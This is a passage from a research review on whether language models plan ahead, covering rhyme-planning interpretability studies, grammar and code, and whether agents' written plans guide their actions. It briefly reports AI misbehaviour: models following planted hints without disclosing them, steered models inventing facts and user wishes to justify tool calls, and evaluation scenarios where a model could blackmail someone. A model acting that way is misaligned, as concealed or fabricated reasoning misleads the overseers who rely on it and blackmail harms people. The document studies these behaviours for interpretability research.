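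By the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", through other features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit", so both the ending and the words before it changed. Injecting a feature for "green" made the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same steering had no effect at any other position.

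They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, the model wrote of "the path of a lone white rabbit", where the earlier words lead naturally to "rabbit". A poem about a chatbot continued "who tried to be helpful and green", where little leads up to "green". The 70% figure counts only last words, so it measures forward planning. The evidence for backward planning comes from a few worked examples, such as the change from "like".

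The 70% figure also doesn't measure how often the model plans without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack features for some words, or the model may not always plan. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. The study shows that a language model can plan this way, but not that it usually does.

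The experiments don't show that the model worked out what line "rabbit" and "habit" would each lead to and selected the better one. Both words were active, which looks a little like search, but the model may simply have used the word with the stronger activation.

### Rhymes in open models

Claude's weights are private, so other researchers turned to models that anyone can download. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 of them, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They used a much simpler method than a transcoder. For each of ten rhyme sounds they collected 85 first lines and averaged the model's activations near the end of the line. To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they added

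s = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

at a single position and let the model write the second line. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Apart from the weakest rhymers, the models hit the new rhyme about as often as they normally hit the original one.

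Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by regeneration. They took a finished second line, removed its last word and the whole first line, and had the model fill in the missing word. The only clue to the rhyme was the rest of the second line, such as "Soaring above bathed in a golden". If a model chooses the earlier words in a line to fit its rhyme, the new word should have the intended sound more often than chance. They estimated chance from how often the other rhyme sounds turned up. All 23 models exceeded chance, and lines written under steering did about as well as ordinary ones. They concluded that implicit planning, their term for latent planning, is universal in models from one billion parameters up.

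Hanna and Ameisen reached nearly the opposite conclusion about couplets in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They traced how the larger models find a rhyme and saw little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Towards the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line ending cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line, a process close to improvisation.

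They also steered the models towards a different rhyme by reversing the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthening those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is respectable given that the 14-billion model normally rhymes only about 60% of the time. Some of the words in the middle of the line changed too. To test whether those changes made the new rhyme more likely, the researchers removed the last word from the original line and from the steered line, and kept steering towards the new rhyme. The model was equally likely to produce that rhyme after either line, so the changes in wording had not prepared for it.

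This result can be consistent with that of the regeneration test. In the Qwen-3 test, the steering still gave the model the new sound when it chose the last word, so it could rhyme even if nothing earlier in the line had prepared for it. Regeneration removes the sound, so the model has only the preparation to rely on. Slight preparation could therefore raise rhyming above chance in the regeneration test but make no difference in the Qwen-3 test.

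Regeneration can't show how early the preparation began, though, because the word "golden", just before the end, is enough to make "light" likely. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such short plans in a minority of couplets, where a feature for a specific word like "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". They also boosted such features while the models continued simple children's stories. Sometimes the models adapted, for instance by writing that a boy "had a recurring dream". But even with the largest model, only about 10% of outputs contained the boosted feature's word, adapted the words before it and stayed coherent.

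The studies also differ over what a model must represent to count as planning. Maar and colleagues accept any early representation of a property of the later word, including its sound. But the first line has already fixed the sound, so a model that represents "-ight" has not yet chosen a word. Steering between "night" and "light" shifted the share of lines ending in a given word by at most about 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models. Their results for all 23 models are therefore mainly evidence about sounds, whereas Claude represented particular words.

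Nainani and colleagues set a stricter test. A feature counts as planning only if it favours a specific later word and if suppressing it has three effects: the next word changes, at least one word in between changes, and the later word disappears. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They ran the test at every word before the last, and no feature passed. Features for small units of sound and for compulsion (the man "had to" grab the carrot) produced "habit" only at the final step.

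The requirement that the next word change is less strict than it may seem, because the test runs again at each word. Claude's "rabbit" and "habit" lines both begin "His hunger was", so removing the plan for "rabbit" doesn't affect those words, but the test could still detect the plan at the next word, "like". A more serious limitation is that this comparison is based on a single couplet.

### The dispute over the line break

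Claude represented its rhyme at the line break, when it was no longer reading the word it had to rhyme with. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. A probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word well in the largest model of each of the three families they tested. In ordinary text, a probe predicting a word the same distance ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

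They then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. They ran a model on two versions of a first line, one ending in "fright" and one in "fear", and copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. They counted the patch as a success if the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the success rates when they patched every layer at that position.

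| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Patching the most effective single layer there redirected 63% of rhymes, but the 95% confidence interval is wide (48% to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of lines. At around layer 30 of 62, patching the rhyme word stopped working and patching the line break started to work. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads that copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching only what those heads copied redirected 57% of rhymes, while patching random sets of heads redirected none.

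In the other models, the rhyme could thus be decoded at the line break, but patching there did not change which rhyme the line ended on. These models may still have used the information at the line break. The original rhyme word was still in the text, and a model that uses both sources may rhyme with that word when they conflict. Even Gemma-3-27B doesn't depend on the line break alone. Maar and colleagues prevented it from attending to the rhyme word, the line break or both, and it still rhymed well as long as it could attend to one of them.

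The measurements in the two studies agree, although Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal and Ma and Rui conclude that only one model plans at the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the rhyme word, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2. The studies differ over whether an effect at the rhyme word is enough to show planning. Ma and Rui also supplied the first three words of each second line and scored only the rhyme, so their results provide little evidence about backward planning.

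A third study, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), at first seemed to confirm the result for Claude in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin injected features for a chosen rhyme word at each position of a prompt in turn. In one poem, the last line began "And found a hidden passage" and the chosen word was "around". Injecting its features at most positions left the word's probability at about 0.00000005, but injecting them at one position raised it to 0.457.

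That position was the last one in the prompt, directly before the rhyme word. Jacopin corrected the paper in July 2026 to say this, and added that later experiments had found that the line break had no causal effect in either model. Making a word more likely immediately before the model writes it is not evidence of planning, because there are no words in between for a plan to influence. The corrected result fits the finding that Gemma-2-2B improvised its carrot couplet.

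Jacopin also reports that six simpler methods, including one that steers with average differences, never produced the intended rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. Average differences have worked elsewhere when applied at the end of the previous line, but Jacopin applied them just before the rhyme word, so the results don't contradict each other.

| Study | What the model had to represent | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
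| Lindsey and colleagues | A specific word | The line break, in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Maar and colleagues | A rhyme sound | The rhyme word in all 23 models, and the line break in two model sizes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A rhyme sound that also improves the words leading up to the rhyme | The end of the first line, but with little effect on the lead-up |
| Ma and Rui | A rhyme sound | The rhyme word in most models, and the line break in Gemma-3-27B |
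| Jacopin | A specific word | Directly before the model writes it |
| Nainani and colleagues | A specific word that also changes the words before it | Directly before Gemma-2-2B writes it |

Differences in definitions and positions explain most of the conflict in the table. It is still unclear how much open models prepare for their rhymes, because the two tests of preparation measure different things and suggest different answers, even for Qwen-3 models, which both studies included.

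### Short plans in grammar and code

Planning is easier to test over shorter distances. Someone who handles financial records is "an accountant", and a model has to write "an" before "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 descriptions like this, and 353 of them need "a". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the informative cases are those that need "an". The smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

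Before writing "a" or "an", the larger models already had active features for the noun that would follow, and these activated other features that promote "an". When the researchers set the noun features to zero, the probability of a correct "an" fell. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", raising the noun features to five times their normal strength made "an" much more likely. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change to the noun features had much effect where the right answer was "a", presumably because the model writes "a" by default.

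A simpler explanation is that the feature for "accountant" might resemble the model's internal code for "an" and so raise that word's probability directly. To test this, the researchers repeated the changes while freezing all the other features, so that only direct effects remained. Removing the noun features then did less damage, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through further steps in the model.

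A second task makes another explanation less likely, namely that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. If there were five dogs and four left, the model should write "there is 1", which nobody would store as one word. The larger models again had features for the number that influenced the verb. Small models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could evidently work out the number, but it didn't influence the verb before it.

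The effect doesn't extend to every language. In Spanish, the models had few features for the coming noun, and changing them barely affected the choice between "el" and "la". Results were better in Chinese, which puts a measure word before a noun, much as English speakers say "a loaf of bread". On ten sentences, swapping the features for one noun with those for another produced the expected measure word up to 52% of the time. Direct effects alone produced it about half as often, so resemblance between the words may explain much of this result.

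Maar and colleagues found that steering from one answer to another, such as from "elephant" to "whale", also shifted the article in all 23 models. But every answer they steered away from takes "an" and every answer they steered toward takes "a", so the steering direction may carry information about the article as well as the noun. The article could therefore change without the noun having caused it, which makes this weaker evidence of planning than it looks.

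They addressed this problem in a small experiment with Gemma 3 27B. A question stated that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and the answer began "Now there". Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, Gemma never answered "1", so the steering must have affected the number in some way other than by changing the verb. In Qwen-3, the verb can affect the number, as the larger models tend to answer "1" if they are forced to start with "is".

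But that question was a favourable case. Across all the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "1" only 9% of the time. Steering in the other direction changed "is" to "are" in about 53% of cases but never changed the number to 3. We would see the same results if the model's choice of verb did not depend on a planned number.

In programming, the later word may be several steps away. Nainani and colleagues applied their stricter test to 60 short programming tasks that a version of Gemma-2-2B further trained to follow instructions could solve. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. When the model was about to write a comma after the name of the list, a feature that favoured the later "1" was already active. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, leaving out the sorting instruction.

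The test labelled 13 tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. A version of the model without instruction training solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In at least one failure, it seemed to be preparing for two different formulas, and suppressing a feature for the wrong formula made it answer correctly.

Some of the features that pass the test are hard to accept as plans. In the task with the two formulas, the earliest such feature is in the model's first layer, at the word "find" in the description of the problem. The first layer has combined very little of the text, so the model is unlikely to have settled on a formula there. The feature may represent something more general that the model needs in order to find the formula later.

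### Whether steering only edits the prompt

Changing activations at the rhyme word can be much the same as changing the word. In one of Ma and Rui's successful examples, the patch replaced "dark" with "night" after the model's first layer, and the second line then ended in "light". The activations at that layer contain little besides the word, so such a patch would change the second line's ending in any model that can rhyme, even one that doesn't start choosing a rhyme until the end of the line. Most of the steering in the 23-model study was also at the rhyme word, typically in the lower layers.

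Maar and colleagues checked a narrow version of this objection. If all the words in a rhyme family ended in the same token, steering might only swap one token for another. But most of the rhyme words are distinct single tokens, and restricting the test to those words hardly changed the results. This rules out an effect of shared spelling, but the steered model may still be treating the first line as if it ended in a different word.

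The objection undermines the claim of forward planning at the rhyme word, because an improviser would also change the ending. It weakens the evidence for backward planning less. If someone openly replaced "wing" with "light" in the first line, and the middle of the second line changed to lead up to the new rhyme, the model would still have had to use that rhyme before reaching it.

Regeneration under steering separates planning from the effect of topic better than regeneration without steering. A line that ends in "wing" is probably about birds, and a second line about birds will make "sing" likely even without planning. With steering towards "-ight", the first line is still about a bird, so its topic can't explain why the second line leads up to "light".

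However, the steering may also introduce a topic, because "light", "night", "bright" and "sight" are related in meaning as well as sound. Averaging over 85 lines removes the subject of any single line but not what the lines have in common. A phrase like "bathed in a golden" might come from a shift towards the topic of light, and the rhyme might follow from that. Researchers could check this by steering with lines about light that end in words with other sounds, such as "lamp" or "dawn", and seeing whether regeneration still produces "-ight" words.

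Interventions at the line break largely avoid the first problem, because the rhyme word stays in the text and still indicates the original sound. Claude still ended its line in "green", and Gemma-3-27B usually rhymed to match the patched line break. Something at that position must have been strong enough to override the rhyme word in the text.

### Whether steering creates the plan

Injecting a plan into a model may show only how the model can use a plan, not whether it normally makes one. Nothing led Claude to end a couplet with "green" until the researchers injected the word. A person who improvises could also end a sentence with "green" if told to, and would probably prepare for it. Some interventions are so strong that they may produce values the model never reaches by itself. In the Qwen-3 couplets, the researchers multiplied the features for the new sound by 7 and those for the old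 one by −3.

Patching disturbs the model less because it uses activations from a real run. But it combines a line break from one poem with a rhyme word from another, which never happens in ordinary writing. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the line break might influence the rhyme only when researchers insert a different representation there. Nainani and colleagues sensibly discard cases in which steering turns the output into nonsense, but a fluent line doesn't prove that the model would have planned it without the intervention.

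Regeneration without steering answers this objection best for rhymes, because nobody alters the model while it writes. All 23 models led up to their own rhymes more often than expected by chance. However, the topic of the first line could explain this result. The steered version of the test rules out that explanation but remains open to the original objection. Together, the two versions make backward planning fairly likely, at least over the last few words of a line.

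Removing a feature the model produced by itself also gives safer evidence than adding one, because removal can't install a plan. When Hanna and Ameisen set the noun features to zero, the models lost some of their ability to write "an", which suggests that they normally rely on those features. The direct-effect control strengthens that conclusion, because the damage shrank when the rest of the computation could not change in response. In the boosting experiments, the same control shows only that the noun's influence passes through other features, not that this also happens at a fifth of the strength.

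No comparable result exists for a whole line of verse. Claude's "rabbit" features were active without any intervention, which is a good sign. But the researchers tested them by pushing them below zero, which may do more than remove them. A better test would set the planned word's features to zero at the line break, in a large set of poems not selected for success, and use regeneration to measure how much of the preparation disappears.

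## Testing whether an agent's written plan guides its actions

A model that plans a rhyme keeps the plan in its activations, but a language model agent often writes its plan out. An agent asked to fix a bug may list the files it will read, the test it will write and the change it expects to make, then work through dozens of steps. Reading this plan doesn't tell us whether it guides what the agent does.

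The agent may have already chosen its actions when it wrote the plan, in which case the text only justifies them. Finishing the task doesn't show that the plan guided the agent either, because many long tasks need only a sensible response to each situation. A coding agent can read an error message, fix the line it points to, run the program again and repeat this fifty times without looking beyond the next step.

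### What reasoning text leaves out

Most research on this problem concerns the reasoning that models write before answering questions. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing hints towards a particular answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models in this study and a similar one from 2025 often followed the hint without mentioning it. The reasoning models in the 2025 study acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time, according to Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Planted hints are artificial, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research that found unfaithful reasoning without them. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

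These studies show that the text can omit a cause of the answer, but not that the text has no effect. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires faithful reasoning both to influence the answer and to disclose every other important influence on it. A written plan can meet the first requirement and fail the second. For example, an agent might check a hotel's ratings because its plan includes that step, but never mention that an advertisement in the prompt drew it to that hotel. Researchers have to change the plan to find out whether it guides the agent.

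### Editing the text

Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error in one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. If the text determines the answer, the new answer should reflect the error. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model.

| Questions | Correct without interference | Answers that became wrong after the edit |
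|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The edits to the maths problems changed numbers or operations, while the other edits inserted false statements. But difficulty explains more of the difference than the kind of edit does. False statements in school maths carried through 6.5% of the time, compared with 64.5% for changed numbers in harder arithmetic.

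A low figure could mean that the model ignores its reasoning, or that it spots the mistake, as a good planner should. In school maths, the model pointed out the error in only 1.6% of cases. Usually it carried on as if the step had been right, so it probably didn't need that part of the text.

Small effects can also come from the way the edits are made. People tend to write sentences that the model would not have produced, and the model may treat them as errors to correct. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten edits to the model's reasoning barely changed how often it did either. When the model regenerated part of the reasoning itself, the new sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

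In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with a key and a locked door. Before each move, the model wrote some reasoning and then picked one of four directions. The researchers combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision, where the model had chosen a different move. On average, the model gave a probability of 60–67% to the move that matched the substituted reasoning and 13–17% to the move it had originally made on that map.

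Adding one sentence that recommended the model's second-choice move usually changed which move it preferred. The preference changed 62.5% of the time even when the model had given its first choice a probability of at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

The text clearly influences the move, but a sentence that names a move is close to an instruction, and a model can follow an instruction without predicting anything. Editing a predicted consequence, for example by writing that the left corridor is a dead end, would be more informative because the model would have to work out the move itself. If it then takes another route, the prediction in the text probably affected its choice.

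### Deleting a plan or swapping it

The simplest test is to delete the whole plan, but this can miss the plan's influence if the agent would usually make the same choice without it. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) studied agents doing customer-service and office tasks. They chose moments when an agent could usefully look up either of two things first, A or B, and supplied a plan that put one of them first. On retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first 90.9% of the time when the plan put A first, 84.9% of the time with no plan, and 0.3% of the time when the plan put B first.

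Swapping the priorities changed the agent's choice by 91 points, while deleting the first plan changed it by only 6, because the agent would usually have looked up A anyway. Someone who only deleted the plan might conclude that the agent hardly used it. In a second sample of retail tasks, the same model without a plan chose A 96.7% of the time, but never did when the customer's records were listed in reverse order. The apparent effect of deleting a plan can therefore depend on the order of the records.

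An agent can also follow its plan closely without doing any better. In airline tasks, switching the plan between looking up A first and looking up B first completely switched what Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up first. It completed 30.8% of tasks with the plan to look up A first, 33.3% with the plan to look up B first and 30.8% with no plan. The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect on task completion, but task success clearly can't measure whether an agent follows its plan.

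Coding agents often follow the steps of a standard plan even when they aren't given one. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 attempts to fix software problems, using four models and eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and check the patch. Without any plan, one of the models, Devstral-small, still mostly worked in this order. When the plan told it to patch the code before reproducing the bug, it often reproduced the bug first anyway. A test using only the standard plan could not have distinguished this trained habit from following the plan.

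All four models still solved fewer problems without the plan, and reminding them of it every five steps helped. But an edit to the plan can lower success even if the agent hasn't lost its guidance. When the researchers removed the step of reproducing the bug, DeepSeek-R1 solved far fewer problems, and in 349 cases it wrote its commands in the wrong format.

The plans in both studies came from outside the agent. A plan an agent writes itself probably matches its habits even more closely, so deleting it may reveal even less. Swapping it for another workable plan would be a better test.

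### Decoding the decision before the reasoning

If the agent decides before it writes, researchers might be able to read the decision from its activations beforehand. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and a list of tools, and had to decide whether to call one. In some cases the correct response was to answer directly, ask for missing information or say that no tool fit.

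The researchers trained linear probes on activations from just before the first word of reasoning and scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.90 in the fourth. Their accuracy dipped early in the reasoning and was almost perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time.

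They tested whether this information affects the decision by steering the models along the difference between the average activations for the two choices. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the decision. Each figure is based on 100 new examples.

| Model and test set | Steered away from calling a tool | Steered towards calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
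| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions. The models often wrote justifications for decisions that steering had caused. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. When steered, it justified setting the volume to 100. Two other language models classified Qwen3-4B's reasoning in cases where steering had made it call a tool on the When2Call set. They agreed on 58 cases, and in 53 of these they found that the reasoning contained invented facts, settings or user wishes.

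*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar result for ordinary questions. When steering pushed models towards a wrong answer, their reasoning sometimes supported that answer with false statements or with an argument from which it did not follow.

These results show that reasoning text can rationalise a decision, but they are weaker evidence that models normally decide before writing their reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no comparison with a probe that sees only the text of the request. When the request is "play Baby Shark" and the tool is a volume control, a reader can guess that the model shouldn't call it, so the probe may have detected how well the tools fit the request. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning, so the effect may not come from the early activations.

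One of their own comparisons suggests that the reasoning contributes to the effect of steering. With reasoning switched off, the same steering reversed fewer of Qwen3-4B's decisions in every condition. For example, steering the model towards using a tool on When2Call reversed 29% of decisions instead of 62%. If the reasoning only justified a decision that was already final, switching it off should have made little difference.

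*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) included the missing baseline, a probe on the text alone. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe on its activations predicted the decision with a score of 0.664, hardly better than the baseline's 0.631. After the model reasoned, the activation probe scored 0.976. When the researchers trained the model to decide without reasoning, a probe at the same early point scored 0.997, so the method can detect an early decision when there is one.

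The high score after the reasoning may come partly from the reasoning, because by then the activations also encode what the model has written. Mendi and Bent therefore edited the text too. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, and replacing it with meaningless filler changed even more. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning kept decisions closer to the originals than filler did, so the content of the reasoning had a modest effect of its own.

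Task difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a model's final answer could be predicted by probes on its activations and by another model reading its reasoning so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probes often identified DeepSeek-R1's final answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the other model improved at nearly the same rate. The difference between the two types of question was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B.

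In the grid with the locked door, GPT-OSS-20B also seems to decide while it writes. Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. During the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 35%, compared with 25% for a random choice among four moves.

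Knowing when an agent chose its action isn't enough to tell whether it planned. An agent might compare several routes in its activations before writing anything, and its text would then describe planning it had already done. Another agent might decide only at the end of its text, by applying a rule that involves no prediction.

### An agent crossing a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examined GPT-OSS-20B on similar grids in more detail. The model could see the whole map and had to reach a goal one move at a time. On the smallest grids, with 7 squares on a side, 97.3% of its moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% on grids with 15 squares on a side. Rotating or mirroring the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit like always heading right.

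When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. It may have planned this detour, or it may have followed a familiar rule from games, "fetch the key, then go to the door". The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards it. A planner that predicted the result of each route would have no reason to go for the useless key. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, so the problem would not have been visible from the success rate alone.

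The researchers also trained probes to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. They predicted all ten at once, so they could not use one predicted move to guess the next. With activations from just after the reasoning, the best probe got the next move right 66% of the time. The best probe for the first five moves used activations from before the reasoning and got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Uniform guessing among four directions would get all five right about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵).

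Uniform guessing is a weak baseline because most efficient routes keep heading towards the goal. If the goal is below and to the right, nearly every move will be down or right, and guessing between those two gets five moves right 0.5⁵ of the time, or 3.1%. Agents also tend to go straight. Suppose a probe gets the first move right half the time and the agent repeats its last move 70% of the time. Predicting the same direction five times would succeed 0.5 × 0.7⁴ of the time, or 12%. These rates are illustrative, but they show that a probe could reach 7.3% using only the goal's rough location.

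The probe's results fit this explanation. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time. If its accuracy had been the same for each later move and independent of the others, it would have predicted all five correctly only 1.2% of the time. It did so 7.3% of the time, so it must have been right about 65% of the time, on average, on each later move when it had the earlier ones right. Both straight runs and a plan would produce that pattern. A probe that receives only the positions of the agent and the goal, or the whole map, would be a much better baseline.

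A low score is also weak evidence against planning. The agent writes new reasoning before every move, so its fifth move depends on text that doesn't exist yet when the probe makes its prediction.

Interventions on the model's activations have not settled whether the written plan guides the agent's actions. Patching activations changed the agent's move only when the researchers patched every layer, either where the model reads the map or just before it names the move. Patching every layer at the map is much like showing the model a different map. Okcu and colleagues steered the model near the end of its reasoning, along directions associated with particular moves, and got the intended move 3.6% of the time, exactly as often as with random directions. Replacing all of one layer's activations for the last 12 tokens worked in 20.8% of cases. The model could still draw on the rest of its reasoning,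 which may be why edits to the text worked so much better.

### Changing the goal or the route midway

An agent guided by a plan should change course when it learns that the plan will fail. A tester could let it write a plan and take a few steps, then move the goal or lock a door near the end of the route, far enough away that the agent's immediate surroundings stay the same. An agent that only responds to its surroundings will carry on until it reaches the locked door, while a planner should change route earlier. The tester should also lock a door that the agent doesn't need, because an agent that changes course after any interruption isn't responding to a predicted failure.

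The grid experiments of Okcu and colleagues can't provide this test as they stand. Before every move, the model receives the current map but none of its earlier moves or reasoning, so it has no earlier plan to revise.

The closest evidence comes from an informal trial in the goal-directedness study. The researchers hid most of the map until the agent came near, and gave it a record of its past moves. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already discovered. Its reasoning was almost entirely about the next step. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model in late 2025, didn't walk into walls but made the other mistakes. The agents look like they revised their plans poorly, but they may also have had trouble keeping track of where they had been.

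An agent can have the right information and still not act on it. Okcu and colleagues give three cases in which the model, when asked, correctly said that a direction was blocked but chose that direction anyway. They also found that the model became right or wrong about some fact on the current map in only 14 of the 682 cases where its preferred move changed during reasoning. Most of these changes therefore did not come from correcting a mistake about the map. They could have come from a new prediction about where a route leads, which the questions did not cover.

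### The model or the whole system

An agent usually includes more than a language model, such as a memory file, tools, a search program or other agents to consult. If the model only translates a delivery problem into formal rules and passes it to a planning program, the system as a whole plans even though the model may not. Adding software doesn't guarantee planning, either. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found little evidence that prompting strategies or agent architectures give such systems the ability to plan. That result doesn't establish how well the strongest models plan by themselves.

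A system that saves a plan may not rely on it to choose later actions. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, had Llama-3.1-70B write a plan for household tasks in a text-based simulation. They then replayed each run with and without the plan in the model's history and compared the model's activations. The difference was 0.453 just before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second, on a scale where 0 means the activations point in the same direction. By the second action, both histories contained the first action and the reasoning for it, which the plan had already influenced, so the drop doesn't show that the model forgot the plan. In Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time instead.

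Mehta and Datta also tested the agent with its history shortened to save space. Success fell from 56.7% with the full history to 22.0% when the software kept only the instructions and the four latest messages, and was 20.7% when it kept the plan as well. The agent apparently needed its record of what it had seen and done more than it needed the plan. The comparison is rough because the surviving records give only overall success rates.

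To find out which part of a system does the planning, a tester could alter each part separately and leave the rest alone.

| Part | What to change | What would suggest that this part guides the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Memory file | Swap the saved plan for another workable one and keep all other notes | The agent switches to the new plan |
| Simulation tool | Swap the predicted results of two actions | The agent switches to the other action |
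| Planning agent | Replace its advice with equally long general advice | Results get worse mainly on problems that need look-ahead |
| Search program | Keep the search but replace the model's suggestions with random legal moves | The system still finds most solutions |

Swapping an agent's predictions while keeping their format tests specifically whether the agent uses them to choose actions. Removing a part of the agent completely is less informative, as with ablation inside a network. For example, an agent that loses the tool for reading files will fail however well it plans.

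The answer may also differ between problems. Leela's chess network can look ahead by itself, but it also abandons many winning moves that the full program's search recovers. We would credit the network with those moves if we tested only the full program, and underestimate how well the program plans if we tested only the network.

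## Which tests from animal research carry over to language model agents

Animal researchers developed criteria for planning that were meant to rule out habits and learned associations. Language model agents can meet some of these criteria for reasons that wouldn't apply to a crow, and other criteria depend on things agents don't have.

The biggest difference between animals and language model agents is in what they have already learned. Lind could estimate how often each raven had practised with a bottle cap, but nobody can do this for a language model, because its training text often runs to trillions of words, as Millière and Buckner note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). That text almost certainly includes project plans, chess commentary, advice on how to plan and published accounts of the spoon test. An agent also has no hunger for a tester to set against a future need. But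 testers can copy an agent, return it to an earlier state and, if they have its weights, examine all its activations, which no animal study can match.

| Animal criterion | Verdict for agents | Agent version | What a non-planner would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new situation | Needs changing | An invented system in which a common habit backfires | Follow the habit and get stuck |
| Success on the first trial | Keeps its force | A task with an irreversible step, and no memory of earlier runs | Fail at first, then improve with feedback |
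| Action for a need not yet felt | Lapses | None | – |
| Choice among several valuable options | Keeps its force, with an extra control | One permission to request before a long job, which may later become useless | Request its usual permission, or the one that matches the wording of the job |
| Spontaneous performance | Needs changing | No instruction to plan, and a later step that only sometimes needs preparation | Prepare equally often in both cases |
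| Transfer across domains | Needs changing | The same problems in several settings, at increasing depth | Fail at depths that vary with how familiar the setting is |

### New situations and first trials

Testing in a new situation is meant to rule out memorised solutions, but rewording a familiar problem may not make it new to a language model. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that a standard puzzle with different character names may still be too close to the training data. It adds that it is unclear how new a problem must be, and that people's test results also depend on earlier exposure.

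The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds conversations by searching a database of all possible exchanges. Language models do more than look up their replies, since, as Millière and Buckner point out, they produce text that isn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. A more serious worry is that they may succeed only on problems that resemble many they have already seen.

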